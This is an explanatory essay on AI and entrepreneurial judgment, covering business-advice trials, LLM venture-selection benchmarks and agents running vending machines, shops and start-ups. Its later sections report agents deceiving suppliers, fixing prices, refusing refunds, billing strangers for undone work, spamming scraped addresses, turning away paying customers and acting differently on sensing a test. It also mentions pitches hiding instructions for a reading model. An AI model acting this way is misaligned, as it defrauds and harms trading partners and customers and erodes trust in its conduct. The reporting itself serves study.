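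This fits the idea that selecting and rejecting are the scarce skills. If an adviser suggests that a car-wash owner cut his prices, advertise or add a service, the value of each suggestion depends on his costs and location, which he has to weigh himself. Agrawal and colleagues take the result as a hint that owners need some minimum level of skill before AI advice helps them. But owners who were doing well at the start may also have had better sites or more cash, which could have made good advice easier to carry out. The trial shows that some owners choose badly from an AI system's suggestions, but it did not test whether an AI system would choose better, because no group let the system decide which advice to follow.

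It is also an early result. GPT-4 is several generations old, most of the owners were using such a tool for the first time, and they were running existing businesses rather than launching something new. Two later experiments are relevant but did not repeat the test. Sun and colleagues (2025), whose work Lu and colleagues review, gave AI assistance to some employees of a technology consulting firm. Supervisors and outside evaluators judged them more creative than employees without it, and the gain was larger among people who monitored their own thinking. Kanis and colleagues (2026) found that people evaluating start-ups with AI had more information overload, which may be one reason AI advice can hurt. Neither experiment measured profits, so they don't show whether a current model would still harm weak businesses.

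In many other workplaces, the weakest workers have gained the most from AI. Agrawal and colleagues give the examples of call centres and software development, where AI supplies a skill that new staff lack. They cite an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024) at a university debating competition that shows both patterns. ChatGPT helped weaker debaters to argue more clearly, and helped stronger ones with credibility and refutation. AI seems to narrow the differences between people when it does the work for them, but it can widen those differences when people must still decide what work to do.

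### Whether the division will last

The 2019 chapter gives a reason to expect the boundary between human and machine work to move. As forecasts improve, people start to apply payoff judgment in situations they used to handle by default. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that others can then study those decisions and program the answers into a machine. New situations may arise as fast as software takes over the old ones, so people won't necessarily run out of decisions to make, but on this account no particular decision remains theirs permanently.

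Their 2025 paper points the other way. It introduces opportunity judgment, the ability to see that there is something to start or improve, which resembles Kirzner's alertness except that the person may be looking. In its simplest version, someone improves a product step by step until she fails to spot a next step. If she spots each one with probability γ, and each is worth *M*, the expected total is

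γ*M* / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, the total is 9*M*. An automated system four-fifths as likely to spot each step would have a γ of 0.72 and a total of about 2.6*M*. A modestly lower chance of spotting each step removes most of the value, because missing one step also means losing all the steps that would have followed. Agrawal and colleagues add that a better tool raises the value of each step for the person using it, and conclude that progress in AI tools may make full automation less attractive.

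This conclusion assumes that the automated system, by definition, never spots more than a person would, and that the person's tool improves while the automated system stays the same. Neither assumption fits AI agents well. The same LLM can assist a founder or run a task alone, so improving it for one use usually improves it for the other. An agent can also change its plan partway through a task, whereas the paper's automated system has to follow judgments fixed in advance. The arithmetic favours whichever side spots more, so if an agent's γ reached 0.95, its total would be 19*M*, more than twice the person's.

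The division therefore looks temporary, and it will probably end at different times for different tasks. Machines could fairly soon take over much of the work of rejecting plans where they have plenty of past plans and results to learn from. They may take longer to learn about the night nurses and the touchscreens, because nobody has written that down. They will always have to learn from the pharmacist how much of her savings she is willing to lose.

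## How well AI picks ventures before the results are known

Rejecting plans is also the part of an entrepreneur's work that outsiders can test most easily. Venture selection means choosing which new businesses to fund before anyone knows the results. Investors do this for a living, and if they record their choices, anyone can check later who chose well. This is Knight's track-record test of judgment, and it can also be applied to models.

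The main difficulty is hindsight, because a model that read about a company's success during training can seem to predict it. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this in their Kickstarter tournament by using projects that did not have results yet.

### Thirty live campaigns

On Kickstarter, people ask the public for money to make a product, and each campaign closes on a set date. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that each sought at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. An LLM condensed each campaign page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the platform's name and the money raised so far. The researchers collected all the forecasts in the 72 hours ending on 2 November 2025 and placed them in a public archive before they knew the final totals.

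Each of 19 LLMs compared all 435 possible pairs of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time to offset any bias towards the project shown first. In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and predicted which project would raise more money. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by how many of their 58 comparisons they won.

The 346 managers all had some experience evaluating business options. Each compared three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined their answers into a single ranking. The researchers also hid text in the summaries that instructed any LLM to use particular words, which exposed managers who had a chatbot do the task. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera. They were students or recent graduates of a leading American MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking, so they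 knew the subject but were not the best investors in the country. Each received $400, and the most accurate received another $400.

The study scores each ranking by Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the number of places by which a forecaster misplaces a project, and there are *n* projects, the score is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. The third column below shows each score as a typical miss, which is the square root of the average *d*².

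| Ranking | Rank correlation | Typical miss, in places | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 12 | 52% |
| Random order | 0 | 12 | 50% |

Putting 79 per cent of pairs in the right order means getting about 344 of the 435 right, compared with about 218 by chance. A project could win most of its comparisons and still miss its funding goal, so the figure doesn't mean that 79 per cent of the projects the model ranked highly did well. Some pairs also hardly matter, since the two totals differed by $100 or less in 23 of them.

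With only 30 projects, luck could explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain the best model's lead over the managers (p = 0.001), but the model's lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of three people also slightly favors the models, because the top score in a larger group will contain more luck. But the average model scored 0.51, still slightly above the best investor. The researchers later repeated the test on 26 new projects, with models only. The scores were somewhat lower, partly because more of the projects had raised almost nothing and were hard to rank, but the models that had led the first time mostly did well again.

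A crude rule would also have done well. Thirteen of the 30 projects were physical products, such as a robot carpet cleaner, and they raised about 95 per cent of the money. The other 17 were apps, websites or other software. Someone who always picked a physical product over software, and guessed at random when both were of the same kind, would have ranked about 69 per cent of pairs correctly, slightly more than the best investor. This rule is easy to find after seeing the results, but someone who knew Kickstarter well might have guessed it beforehand. The models may have had a small advantage here, because their instructions addressed them as crowdfunding experts, while the managers' survey introduced the projects as startup ventures, though the summaries could mention crowdfunding.

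So part of the task was probably to recognise which group a project belonged to and how such projects usually do, which Knight would have called risk. The best models did better than the crude rule, which suggests they also used information about the individual projects. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to forecast better, but scores on a test of broad academic knowledge were barely related to forecasting performance. This is some evidence against the idea that LLMs only repeat what people have written most often, though it is weak because it comes from only 19 models.

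### Why adding people to the best model didn't help

The researchers formed "teams" of people and models by averaging their separate rankings, without any discussion between them. Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's 0.74 alone.

Averaging often improves forecasts because different people's mistakes cancel out. Whether it does so depends on how good each forecaster is and how similar their forecasts are. If two forecasts have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the results, and *c* with each other, an equal average of the two has a correlation with the results of roughly

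(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2*c*).

The investors' rankings had correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 with those of the top models. At 0.58, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.45) / √3.16, or 0.67, which matches what the researchers found. At 0.2, it gives 0.77, an improvement on the model's 0.74. So the investor's less accurate ranking could still have helped if it had contained more information missing from the model's. The managers' pooled ranking was so weak that it could have helped only if it had tended to disagree with the model's.

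Everyone in the tournament read the same summaries, so it was hard for people to know anything beyond them. An investor who could call the founders might add more. The study also offers little evidence on what happens when a person and a model discuss a project before either decides.

Larger groups of models didn't help much either. The three best models together scored about 0.69. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini scored 0.77 as a pair, but that gain could easily be due to chance. However, nobody could have known which model was best before the results came in. In October 2025, an investor choosing one model might reasonably have picked one of Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on most standard tests but ranked near the bottom of the LLMs in this one. Averaging several models would at least have protected that investor from a bad choice.

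### Agreement with investors

Before anyone ran such a tournament, researchers often compared models' ratings of ventures with investors' ratings instead of with how the ventures turned out. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, asked GPT-3.5 to score 138 business plans from a startup competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average scores of the judges, who were venture capitalists and angel investors (people who invest their own money in new firms).

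In another experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 the problem descriptions written by ten applicants to a European startup programme and had it write the rest of each business plan. They showed the founders' and the model's plans to 250 people with investment experience, who didn't know who had written each plan. These evaluators rated the model's plans slightly higher, by 0.14 standard deviations, and were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the programme. The model did better than the applicants the programme had rejected, but no better than those it had accepted.

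These were striking results for a model that is now several generations old, but they don't show that it could tell good businesses from bad ones. Investors and models may both give high scores to confident plans with large markets, and so agree even when both are wrong. Suppose that investors' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how ventures eventually do. If a model's scores have a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' scores, their correlation with the results could in principle be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.97. A model that matched investors perfectly would also have a correlation of 0.3 with the results, so a model can only do better than investors if its scores differ from theirs.

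The 2024 study also found that the model agreed with the judges' average more than individual judges agreed with one another. Some of this difference is not evidence of expertise, because averaging three to five judges' assessments removes much of each judge's inconsistency and makes the average easier to agree with than any one judge.

### Models that remember the winners

Testing models against past results brings back the problem of hindsight. Kleinert and Urbig (2026) gave LLMs the pitches of 171 ventures that had already sought funding. The models were good at identifying which had raised money. They also seemed to predict which had survived, but this accuracy came largely from online information about some of the ventures in their training data. Extra information sometimes improved the models' evaluations and sometimes caused human-like errors, such as following the crowd.

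One remedy is to disguise the ventures. For *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) collected the education and work histories of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018, and removed the names, places and dates. Nine LLMs then predicted which founders would succeed. A founder counted as successful if the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange for more than $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. Nine per cent of the founders met this standard. The results for three of the models, scaled to 1,000 founders of whom 90 succeeded, were roughly as follows.

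| Model | Founders picked | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 494 | 62 |

To compare such different strategies, the benchmark combines precision *P*, the share of picks that succeed, with recall *R*, the share of all successes that the model finds:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*).

This formula gives more weight to precision, on the assumption that a bad investment costs more than a missed one. GPT-4o had the highest combined score, 25 per cent, with a precision of 29 per cent and a recall of 16 per cent. GPT-5, a newer and generally stronger model, scored only 16 per cent because it picked so few founders.

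A model with web search identified 77 per cent of a sample of successful founders from their original profiles, but only 15 per cent from the final, disguised version. With less disguised profiles, GPT-4o's combined score rose from 25 to 36 per cent, and the score of o3, another OpenAI model, rose from 21 to 40 per cent. These profiles also contained more useful detail, but Chen and colleagues suspect that most of the increase came from the models recognising the founders. Older studies that did not disguise the companies may therefore have measured the models' memory as much as their ability to predict success.

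GPT-4o's picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as the average founder in the data, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture firms in the real market, where only 1.9 per cent of founders succeed. Chen and colleagues warn that the two figures may not be comparable. If GPT-4o recognised successes and raised false alarms at the same rates in the real market, about 7.4 per cent of its picks would succeed, against 5.6 per cent for the leading firms, so the different success rates are not the main problem. But those firms could only invest where founders would take their money. Unlike real investors, the models also seldom had to judge firms that did moderately well, because the benchmark counts a company sold for $50 million, for example, as neither a success nor a failure.

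The models in this test also had no information about what each company sold beyond its general industry. They would have had a record of the pharmacist's ten years of supplying care homes, but no description of her machine. VCBench therefore shows that a founder's past is informative and that LLMs can use it, but it can't show whether a model would recognise a good new product.

A later benchmark, *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026), left out even the career histories. It used 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website whose members vote and comment on new products. The task was to predict which companies would raise a Series A, usually their first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. This happened after 0.78 per cent of the launches. The researchers gave three Gemini models only anonymous figures such as votes, comments and daily rank. They scored the models by average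 precision, which is 1 if all the successes come at the top of the ranking and about 0.008 if the order is random. The highest-scoring Gemini model reached 0.034, and the most capable of the three reached 0.023. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.044.

The regression had an advantage because it had learned from about 47,000 launches with known results, while the Gemini models saw no examples. Removing the words also took away the information LLMs use best. Tests on past ventures seem to involve a tradeoff, because a full description of a famous company lets the model recall what happened, while one that prevents this may leave out the reasons the company did well. The Kickstarter tournament avoided this problem because no person or model could have had access to the results.

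### When one company makes most of the profit

Most of these scores count every success equally, or every pair of ventures. An investor's profit can depend on a single company.

Suppose that a model chooses from 1,000 new ventures, of which 20 will succeed greatly. It picks 50 and finds five of the 20. One pick in ten succeeds, compared with one in fifty for random choice, so by the usual measures the model is very good. Each investment costs $1 million. The 980 failures return nothing, 19 of the successes return $10 million each, and one giant returns $810 million. If the model is as likely to find the giant as any other success, its $50 million of investments has a one in four chance of returning $850 million and a three in four chance of returning $50 million.

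| What the 50 picks include | Chance | Money back on $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary successes | 75% | $50 million |
| Four ordinary successes and the giant | 25% | $850 million |

On average the fund gets back $250 million, five times what it invested. But three times in four it only gets its money back, even though it picks five times as many successes as random selection would, because it misses the one venture that made 81 per cent of the money returned by all 1,000 ventures.

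The average also depends on the giant being as easy to find as the others. A model that has learned what successful companies usually look like might be worse at spotting one that resembles none of them. If its chance of picking the giant were 5 per cent, the same as picking at random, it would get back $90 million on average. If it never picked the giant, it would only break even. Its precision and recall would be the same in all three cases.

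Funding for the Kickstarter projects was almost as uneven. Two of them, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised about 69 per cent of the total. Csaszar and colleagues therefore also compared the money raised by each forecaster's five favourites with the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers' full ranking was hardly better than chance, but their five favourites raised 85 per cent as much as the top five. The best investor's favourites raised 50 per cent as much. Eleven models did about as well as the managers, and the other models' favourites raised less than half as much as the top five. Five projects picked at random would raise about 19 per cent as much on average.

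These figures make the case for models less clear. The pooled opinion of ordinary managers was as good as most of the best models at choosing five projects. But the two largest projects accounted for 78 per cent of the top five's money, so a forecaster's score depends mostly on whether it included both. One version of Grok 4, a model from xAI, captured 89 per cent and another captured 42 per cent, but a difference that depends on two projects is weak evidence of skill. Rank correlation uses all 30 projects and is much less sensitive to luck, but investors care less about it.

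The best evidence would be the published returns of funds that let an algorithm choose their investments, but none of these studies reports any. In *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) say that public datasets rarely contain the returns or complete losses of real funds. They tested an AI screening system on the past investments of Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager that uses it to help its analysts. Among 142 investments at least three years old, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how much each investment had multiplied in value. An LLM without the system's extra checks reached 0.38.

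People had already chosen all of these investments, so the test shows only that the system could sort companies that had passed human scrutiny. The test also allowed some hindsight, because the system searched today's web for evidence to support a company's claims, and companies that do well leave more evidence behind. For investments that later more than doubled, the system found outside support for 64 per cent of the factual categories it scored, compared with 38 per cent for those that failed completely. A score based on this support alone had a correlation of 0.22 with the results, so hindsight may explain part of the 0.45 correlation.

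The fund's accounts also show how slowly cash returns arrive. Sapphire's investments since 2015 were valued at £417 million in July 2026, but investors had received only £46 million of that in cash, and the rest was an estimate. None of the 73 investments from the last two years had failed completely, but that may just be because they had not had time to.

### A trial with money at stake

All the tests so far begin after somebody has started a venture or at least designed a product, so they don't measure whether a model would have found the opportunity itself. The pharmacist could have entered her machine in the Kickstarter tournament, but only after noticing the waste and working out what to do about it.

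The Kickstarter summaries were standardised too. A real investor has to decide what to ask, and might learn about the night nurses and the touchscreens only by visiting a care home. Founders who know that a model will read their pitch may also write it to score well with the model, or even hide instructions in the document. Tang and Carson describe defences against such instructions but did not test them. The founders in the Kickstarter tournament did not know they were in it, so none of them was trying to manipulate a model.

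Feedback came within weeks, and the forecasters had no money in the ventures. The most an investor in the tournament could lose was a $400 bonus. Having something to lose wouldn't necessarily make a model more accurate, but it would change the task. The forecasters had to rank 30 projects, and a ranking has a first place even if every project is a bad investment. The pharmacist has to decide whether to spend $400,000 on her machine, and she doesn't need to know whether it is better than a vacuum cleaner. The forecasts also had no effect on the ventures, whereas if many funds used the same model, their bids would raise the price of whatever it recommended.

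A longer trial could give a model and a group of experienced investors the same amount of money, the same pool of new businesses and the same right to question the founders. The businesses would arrive one at a time, as Chen and colleagues propose for a future version of their benchmark, so each side would have to decide whether to spend now or wait for something better. The human sample should be large. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for evaluating startups, could compare the system only with venture capitalists' record on six companies they had invested in.

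A third fund would choose by lottery among businesses that had passed basic legal and financial checks, providing a baseline for judging the other two funds' choices. All three would leave the founders alone after investing, because good advice or a famous investor's name could make a poor choice succeed. As *DIALECTIC* points out, nobody can observe how a company would have done with a different investor. After ten years, the researchers would compare the cash each fund had received rather than valuations.

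The trial would need many separate pools of businesses. In the example of the 1,000 ventures, a good model finds the giant in one pool out of four and a lottery finds it in one out of twenty, so with only one pool, probably neither would find it. Across 20 pools, the model would find about five giants and the lottery about one. The model would also be long out of date by the time the results came in. The fund could switch to the best available model every year, but the trial would then test a policy of relying on AI rather than any particular system.

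To test judgment under Knightian uncertainty, the trial would also need independent judges to mark the businesses that had no close precedent before any money was invested. If the model outperformed investors on familiar businesses but not on unprecedented ones, that would support the view that machines depend on being able to group a case with others. If it outperformed them on both, people who hold that view would need to explain what the investors' judgment was adding. Researchers could get a rough first answer within a couple of months, without waiting ten years, by having judges mark the most unusual campaigns in another Kickstarter tournament.

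## What happened when AI agents were given businesses to run

AI agents have now run businesses, first in simulations and then with real money. They have had to order stock, answer complaints and live with a decision for most of a year, which nobody in the Kickstarter tournament had to do. Most of the real businesses have lost money. But the trials rarely included people attempting the same task, so it is often hard to tell whether an ordinary founder would have done better.

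### One simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents run businesses. An agent starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as it can from one vending machine over a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the average year-end bank balance over several runs, so unsold stock doesn't count.

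Andon Labs added problems it had encountered with real machines. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent also has to keep track of arrangements it made months earlier.

The scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September.

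| Model | Average final balance | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining or by finding a better supplier. Only buying at good prices has much to do with business sense.

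Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. That strategy would gain about $171 a day, roughly four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. The agents' record has been rising by some $822 a month, and at that pace they would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though the pace may change. An ordinary person who had to discover the suppliers and the demand from scratch might earn much less than the estimate.

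Vending-Bench contains little Knightian uncertainty, because the goods are familiar and the software calculates sales from price and weather in a way that an agent can learn by trial and error. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how one agent, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the simulation and recalled from the published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, the agent suspected a set-up. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs' description of the benchmark mentions suppliers that cheat or fail. But its score reflects its caution about being tested as well as its business skill, and the two are hard to separate.

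### Truces, false quotes and refunds

In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The July 2026 round involved Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), each agent was told to make more money than the others. The agents could report misconduct to a management address, but every report got the same automated reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened.

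According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by the software developer Reece (2026), all three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol soon proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

Undercutting the others can be very profitable. Suppose 90 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine, and split equally if prices are the same. While the truce holds, each agent sells 30 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and earns $19.50. An agent that undercuts by a cent sells all 90 at a margin of 64 cents and earns $57.60. Its advantage lasts only until the others check its price. If they match it, each earns $19.20, and after enough rounds of this the price approaches $1.50, where nobody earns anything.

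Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It also invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. In six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

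Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when running a machine alone, but TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both wrongly report that figure as its average in this contest. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, puts the contest balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5, which broke the most agreements, therefore came second. Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 only about $108 a run compared with Sol, so it made little difference to the result.

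The instruction to make more than rivals explains some of this conduct. An agent given that instruction gains from a price war that costs it $100 and each rival $300, although an ordinary owner would not want one. The instruction can't explain everything, because lying to a supplier also helps an agent whose only aim is a large balance. In September, Andon Labs found no collusion among Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misstated terms it had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

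Opus 4.8's losses on Vending-Bench seem to come more from gullibility than from honesty, although earlier results might suggest that honest agents earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model did much worse than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, though it still joined some price cartels. It lost money partly by falling for fraudulent suppliers, and a buyer can refuse to pay a swindler without being dishonest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then describes a return of the old tactics. Fable 5 told a supplier about a competing quote that did not exist, and in other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

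It is also unclear how far such conduct would carry over to real trade. A person who bluffs at poker may never lie to a supplier, and an agent that suspects it is in a game may likewise deceive other players when it would not deceive a real trading partner. In real trials, however, some agents have sent false bills to real people, which is partial evidence that the conduct does carry over.

### Four business skills in one simulated shop

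A single balance also doesn't show why an agent did badly. In *Business Arena* (August 2026), Pan, Lian and colleagues tried to fix this with a larger simulation, built mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba. An agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. The products, prices and delivery times come from real listings on Alibaba.com. The agent chooses what kind of shop to open, must get permits before entering a market, and faces changing tariffs, rival sellers and rumours that may be false. Pan and colleagues separate four capabilities.

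| Capability | What it involves | What failure looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making under uncertainty | Gathering signals, checking them and changing one's mind | A programmed strategy that followed every rumour ended with $6,600 less than one that checked them |
| Strategic planning under constraints | Deciding what to sell and how much capital to commit | Qwen 3.7 Max put only 22 per cent of its starting capital to work |
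| Insight-to-action alignment | Turning a sound plan into correct orders and prices | MiniMax M2.5 knew that delivery costs varied by country but charged one price everywhere, and in one run sold 98 of 142 orders below cost |
| Cooperation and competition | Bargaining, serving buyers and watching rivals | Gemini 3.1 Pro turned only 57 per cent of inquiries into sales, against 84 per cent for Opus 4.8 |

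The MiniMax agent had the relevant belief but failed to act on it. Someone who read only its accounts might have concluded that it misunderstood the market.

Fifteen models each ran the shop ten times, and 51 per cent of the runs lost money. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average final worth of $188,488 despite poor customer service. GPT-5.5 recovered from a bad plan in one run. On day 19 it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, so it stopped its purchasing program, sold off the slow-selling goods, paused its advertising and reset its prices.

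A strategy designed by Pan and colleagues reached $436,195. After subtracting the starting capital, its profit was more than three times the best model's. The strategy was a fixed program that updated its estimates of demand as sales came in and used them to set prices and reorder stock. It had access only to the information the agents had, but its designers had also built the market and knew what kinds of evidence mattered there. The gap therefore estimates how much more profit was available, but is weaker evidence of how an experienced trader would have done on a first attempt.

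The program's success also shows that an agent in the arena can turn most of its uncertainty into risk if it reads the public signals properly. Those signals were enough to recover the hidden ranking of opportunities with a correlation of 0.972. Reading them is a business skill, and current agents have been poor at it, but the pharmacist had no such signals for a machine that nobody had rented before.

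### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, sold snacks and other goods in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Anthropic considered a small shop a good preliminary test of whether AI could manage resources for days or weeks without help.

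Claudius ran its business badly. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold them tungsten cubes for well below what it had paid. It gave staff 25 per cent off although nearly all its customers were staff. It invented an account and told customers to send their payments there. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, although a six-pack costs about $15 online. For a while it insisted that it was a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on the second phase that the first had lost money.

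The Irn-Bru offer matters most for judgment. Kirzner's entrepreneur notices opportunities that others overlook, but this one didn't have to be noticed because the customer stated the product and the price in a message.

For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model running Claudius, gave it better records of customers and costs, and made it follow procedures, such as checking a product's price and delivery time before promising it. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. Seymour Cash was probably not the reason, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

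The new model and the new procedures were introduced together, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. The market was also unusual because many customers enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper. There was no comparison shop. An ordinary vending machine with a fixed markup would have been a useful one, because customers can't negotiate its prices.

### A shop, a café and three purchased firms

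*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. The largest is Andon Market in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026 with a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. An agent called Luna runs it, and Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that Luna has human employees.

The lease makes this a more serious commitment than the lunchroom. Spread over 36 months, $100,000 is less than $2,800 a month for rent, wages and stock. One full-time employee on $20 an hour would cost about $3,500 a month. So the shop has to cover most of its costs from sales almost from the start. Three days or even three months of trading is too short a time to tell whether it will.

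Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. The café was still unprofitable in November 2026. Cafés run by people often lose money in their first months too, so the loss is weak evidence against Mona without accounts from similar Stockholm cafés that opened at about the same time to compare it with.

A café is harder to run than a vending machine because its food spoils. The founders discussed this with Latent Space under the heading of rotten tomatoes. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic. If a sandwich costs $3 to make and sells for $9, and leftovers are thrown away, the café should make one more as long as the chance of selling it is above one in three. With two months of sales records, a spreadsheet can estimate that chance for a wet Tuesday. In the first week there are no records, so whoever orders the bread has to guess.

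Skyfall, an AI company, instead bought existing businesses, and reports that its agent, Steve, has been running three of them since 2026. Because an earlier founder had already found the customers and a product they would pay for, the trial is informative about management but gives little evidence about founding. Steve's results can be compared with the accounts from before the purchase, but the comparison has to allow for how similar firms did over the same period. If a firm's profit rose from $10,000 to $11,000 a month after Steve took over, while profits at similar firms rose by 15 per cent, then the firm probably did worse than it would have under its old manager.

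Listen's agent worked at an earlier stage, before there was a business to run. According to the company, it carried out 2,000 interviews and tested about 100 concepts. This is far more than a founder could manage alone, and it resembles the cheap search that makes AI attractive in Stigler's model. But when so many concepts are tested, one is likely to score well by chance. If the interviews were spread evenly, each concept got 20. Suppose each of the 100 concepts appeals to 30 per cent of people. The chance that at least one appeals to 11 or more of its 20 interviewees is about 82 per cent, so the winner will probably seem to appeal to more than half the public when it appeals to less than a third. Interviewing a fresh group about the winner alone would expose the error. Asking them to pay a deposit would be better still, since people often praise products that they don't buy.

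### Agents that chose their own business

In most of these trials, the owner had already chosen the type of business. Two companies have recently let the agents choose it, which brings their trials closer to what Klein would count as setting goals.

In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave the agent an existing business, a simple iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. The agent had 24 hours, $350 and a computer. It improved the software, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It finished with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the full loss at $447.

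In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None made any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for over 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on running the models and only $360 on real transactions, so a fair account of such a business has to include the cost of the AI.

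Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* sets stricter limits on the agents' conduct. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses they had devised themselves. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. The agents could not approach strangers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

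| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. It had concluded that inaction was the most profitable strategy, and it was right, given how the others did. An owner who kept the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every agent. But *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026) reports that Andon Labs thought Astra had reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. The maxmin rule is also flawed in relying more on pessimism than on data.

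Fable 5.2 found things that strangers would pay for. Its highest sales came from same-day funeral programmes ($338 from two customers) and energy-code reports for builders ($316 from four). The funeral business still lost $503, so it must have spent about $840 to win those two customers.

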